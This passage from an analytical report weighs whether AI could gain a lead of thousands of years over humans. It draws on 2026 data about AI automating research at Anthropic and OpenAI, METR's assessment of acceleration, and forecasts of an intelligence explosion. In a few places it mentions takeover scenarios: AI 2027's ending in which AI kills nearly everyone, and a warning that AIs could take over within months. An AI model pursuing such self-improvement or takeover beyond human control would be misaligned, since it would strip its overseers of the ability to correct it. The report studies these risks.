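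An army of 2026 would have an overwhelming advantage over one from 1800, because it could find its enemy by satellite and attack from the air. Two centuries of modern progress can therefore be enough for such an advantage, and an AI wouldn't need to be thousands of years ahead to have one. Better weapons don't guarantee victory, though. At Isandlwana in 1879, about 20,000 Zulu soldiers, armed mainly with spears, destroyed a British force of some 1,800 that had modern rifles and artillery.

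People who are behind can also catch up much faster than the leaders advanced. Japan had no steam-powered navy when American warships arrived in 1853, but in 1905 it destroyed most of a Russian fleet. It had caught up partly by buying ships and copying foreign methods. Similarly, how long an AI's advantage lasted would depend both on whether people could understand and use its inventions and on how long they would have needed to make them alone.

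The comparison between hunter-gatherers and an industrial state seems to fit a claim about 10,000 years best, since farming began roughly that long ago. But Bostrom points out that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. One reason is that there were so few people to invent things. He puts the population 10,000 years ago at about five million. If it had stayed at that level for the previous 10,000 years, the people of that period would together have lived about as many years as today's population lives in six.

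Karnofsky gives another indication that early progress was slow. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. If pages measured progress, everything discovered before 1500 would have taken about 90 years at the average rate since then, and everything discovered up to the book's publication in 1989 would have taken fewer than 600. Like Modis's milestones, the book probably favours recent events. But even if the discoveries before 1500 deserved ten times as many pages, the total would be less than 1,400 years.

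"Ten thousand years ahead" can therefore mean two very different gaps. If it means a gap like the one between hunter-gatherers and us, as in Cotra's forecast, it may amount to only several hundred years of progress at modern rates. If it means 10,000 years at modern rates, the AI would have to make about 17 times as much progress as humans have made in all of history, going by Asimov's page count.

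## What measurements and forecasts of 2026 support

A lead of thousands of years would have to begin with faster research, and in 2026 people could start to measure the speedup at AI companies. AI systems at these companies now do part of the work on their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of this work their systems do, and METR has examined some of Anthropic's internal data.

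### How much of AI research is automated

Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By November it was writing over 90% of the changes to the company's main codebase, according to *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI milestones that Alan Thompson began in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic.

These shares don't measure speed. Claude's share is 90% whether engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds nine times as much, or engineers write a tenth of what they used to and Claude writes the rest. The total did grow at Anthropic, from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May to over 30,000 in September, but progress doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said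 this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

A more relevant figure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe such work as completed by AI with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how accurately they rate their own contributions.

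In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. That direction seems to matter a lot, since OpenAI estimated in a November update that by October its agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% to 46%.

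Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff told the company that the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update. One researcher who works on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said an agent had suggested important ideas.

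OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team does equally well with agents and 60% of its people, each person produces about 1.7 times as much. That is a large gain for a tool, but modest compared with how much the agents were used. By October, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per day.

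Independent tests of AI on whole research projects are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the failure fits OpenAI's account, in which agents are good at carrying out research and people supply most of the ideas.

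### Time horizons on tests and at work

By the spring of 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its time horizons on over a hundred software tasks, but few of those were long enough to challenge the best models. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had used estimates for the rest.

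Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. The new suite contains more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human times are again estimates. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

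The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters more for sciences with slow and expensive experiments than for software.

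In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam argues that even the results for software are misleading. He compares the published trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. He finds that agents handle far shorter tasks inside the companies than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected.

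OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer. The table's figures come from the same kind of fit, but with only two points for each month. Each point places a group of tasks at the middle of its range of lengths on a logarithmic scale. Neither OpenAI nor Naam made this fit.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
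|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Naam is clearly right about the level, since a horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of a working week. He is also right about growth at 80% reliability, although those values lie outside the range of the data. But at 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the success rates understate the progress.

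### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether automation speeds up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

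Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a result quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

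The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR itself raised further doubts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026): the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows much less acceleration. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024.

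Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

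METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is surprising because one would expect a company to exaggerate how useful its own product is. An earlier review by METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

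Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Both figures could be right if about 45% of the work of improving models went no faster than before. The other 55% would take a twelfth of the time, so the whole would take about half as long. Waiting for training runs and experiments could account for much of that 45%.

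People also give lower numbers when asked about value instead of speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

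### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company that adopts a better tool may speed up once and then continue at the new pace, so a doubled pace doesn't by itself mean that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by Cunningham and colleagues, conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate, they add, would require data on how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, but companies publish little of this data.

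The growth equation for AI software gives a rough idea of where the threshold lies. The following calculation comes from none of these sources. Suppose people and chips stay fixed, and doubling software quality multiplies total research effort by 2^*s*, where *s* would be 1 under full automation. Progress then accelerates only if

*s* × *r* > 1.

*s* would have to exceed 0.72 if *r* were 1.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' example, or 0.83 if *r* were 1.2. Nobody has measured *s*. It differs from the 26% of research that Claude "leads", because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

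Anthropic has a simpler threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if abilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but had not found a sustained doubling. In the documents for its share sale in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

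Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Experiments in which a model trains itself are still small. Thompson's list describes one by Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a model solved tasks, judged its own results and then trained on the best of them. After two rounds, AI judges from other companies rated its work above the original model's in 69.9% of comparisons. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue, and in most earlier experiments of this kind they levelled off.

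A trend in automation also depends on companies wanting to continue it. Anthropic says that when it trained Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, it deliberately limited the skills that most directly speed up AI development to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people, most of them researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

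The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Only 14% of the 182 researchers the interviewers invited took part. The interviewers recruited seven of the participants because they had written on the subject, and ten through personal contacts or recommendations. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI with exponential growth in capabilities, until the process no longer needs people. This definition doesn't specify a speed, so it would cover AI whose abilities doubled every year as well as AI whose abilities doubled every week.

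In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed almost 2,800 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It gave a few hundred of them an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Slightly more than half gave it at least roughly even odds, but fewer than a third thought it likely.

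In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked how soon technology would improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty. Most respondents expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one. Neither question covered a speed-up of a hundred or a thousand times, so the answers can't show how many researchers would expect one.

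The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. In its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. AI counted as AGI only if it could beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. These answers don't show how fast science would advance after AGI arrived. The institute thinks that recent benchmark results make the median expert look much too cautious.

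The most dramatic published numbers come from *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that AI methods would progress 25 times as fast as with human researchers alone once AI matches the best human AI researchers, 250 times as fast once AI is far better than them, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. In one of its two endings, people keep control, and fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive within about two years. In the other, AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. *AI 2027* does not estimate how many years of ordinary progress the new technology represents in either ending.

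METR's assessment led many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to shorten their timelines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, another post by Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. This sensitivity is a good reason to treat 2027 as only a possibility.

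### Comparing the forecasts with 10,000 years

No survey or quantitative model described above forecasts tens of thousands of years of progress in science and technology. The table shows how long 10,000 years of progress would take if the pace given by each survey or model never changed. The last column is this report's own calculation. A year of progress means something different in each row.

| Source | What speeds up | Pace found or forecast | Time for 10,000 years of progress |
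|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | AI ability on well-defined tasks | 2 times | 5,000 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI progress | 3 times, with an 18% chance if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 3,300 years |
| Chan and colleagues | AI software | 10 times after 17 months | 1,000 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology | At least 10 times | At most 1,000 years |
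| AI Impacts survey | Technology | More than 10 times, with mixed opinions on whether it will happen | Under 1,000 years |
| *AI 2027* | AI methods | 2,000 times with superintelligence | 5 years |

Only the last row comes close to the claim, and it concerns research on AI alone. At 2,000 times the normal pace, AIs would use up the 34 years of possible gains in training efficiency in about six days. AI methods could continue to improve in other ways, but *AI 2027* gives no reason to think that those improvements could amount to thousands of years of progress.

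Cotra's forecast of 10,000 years of progress by 2050 reaches the claimed range, but it is her personal judgement rather than the output of a survey or a model, and it counts calendar years since hunter-gatherer times.

Research labour and the length of tasks AI can complete would both reach tens of thousands of years if present trends continued long enough. Research labour could get there in about four years if the number of AI researchers grew tenfold a year. Task length would reach 20,000 working years in late 2032 if it started from a working week in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months. If it started from the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data and doubled every five months, it would get there in about 2036.

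Thousands of people might share a task that would take one person 20,000 years and finish it within a few years, so an AI with a time horizon of that length would not be 20,000 years ahead of humans. METR also could not test for such a horizon, because it would have to estimate how long people take, and it already relies on estimates for most tasks longer than a working day.
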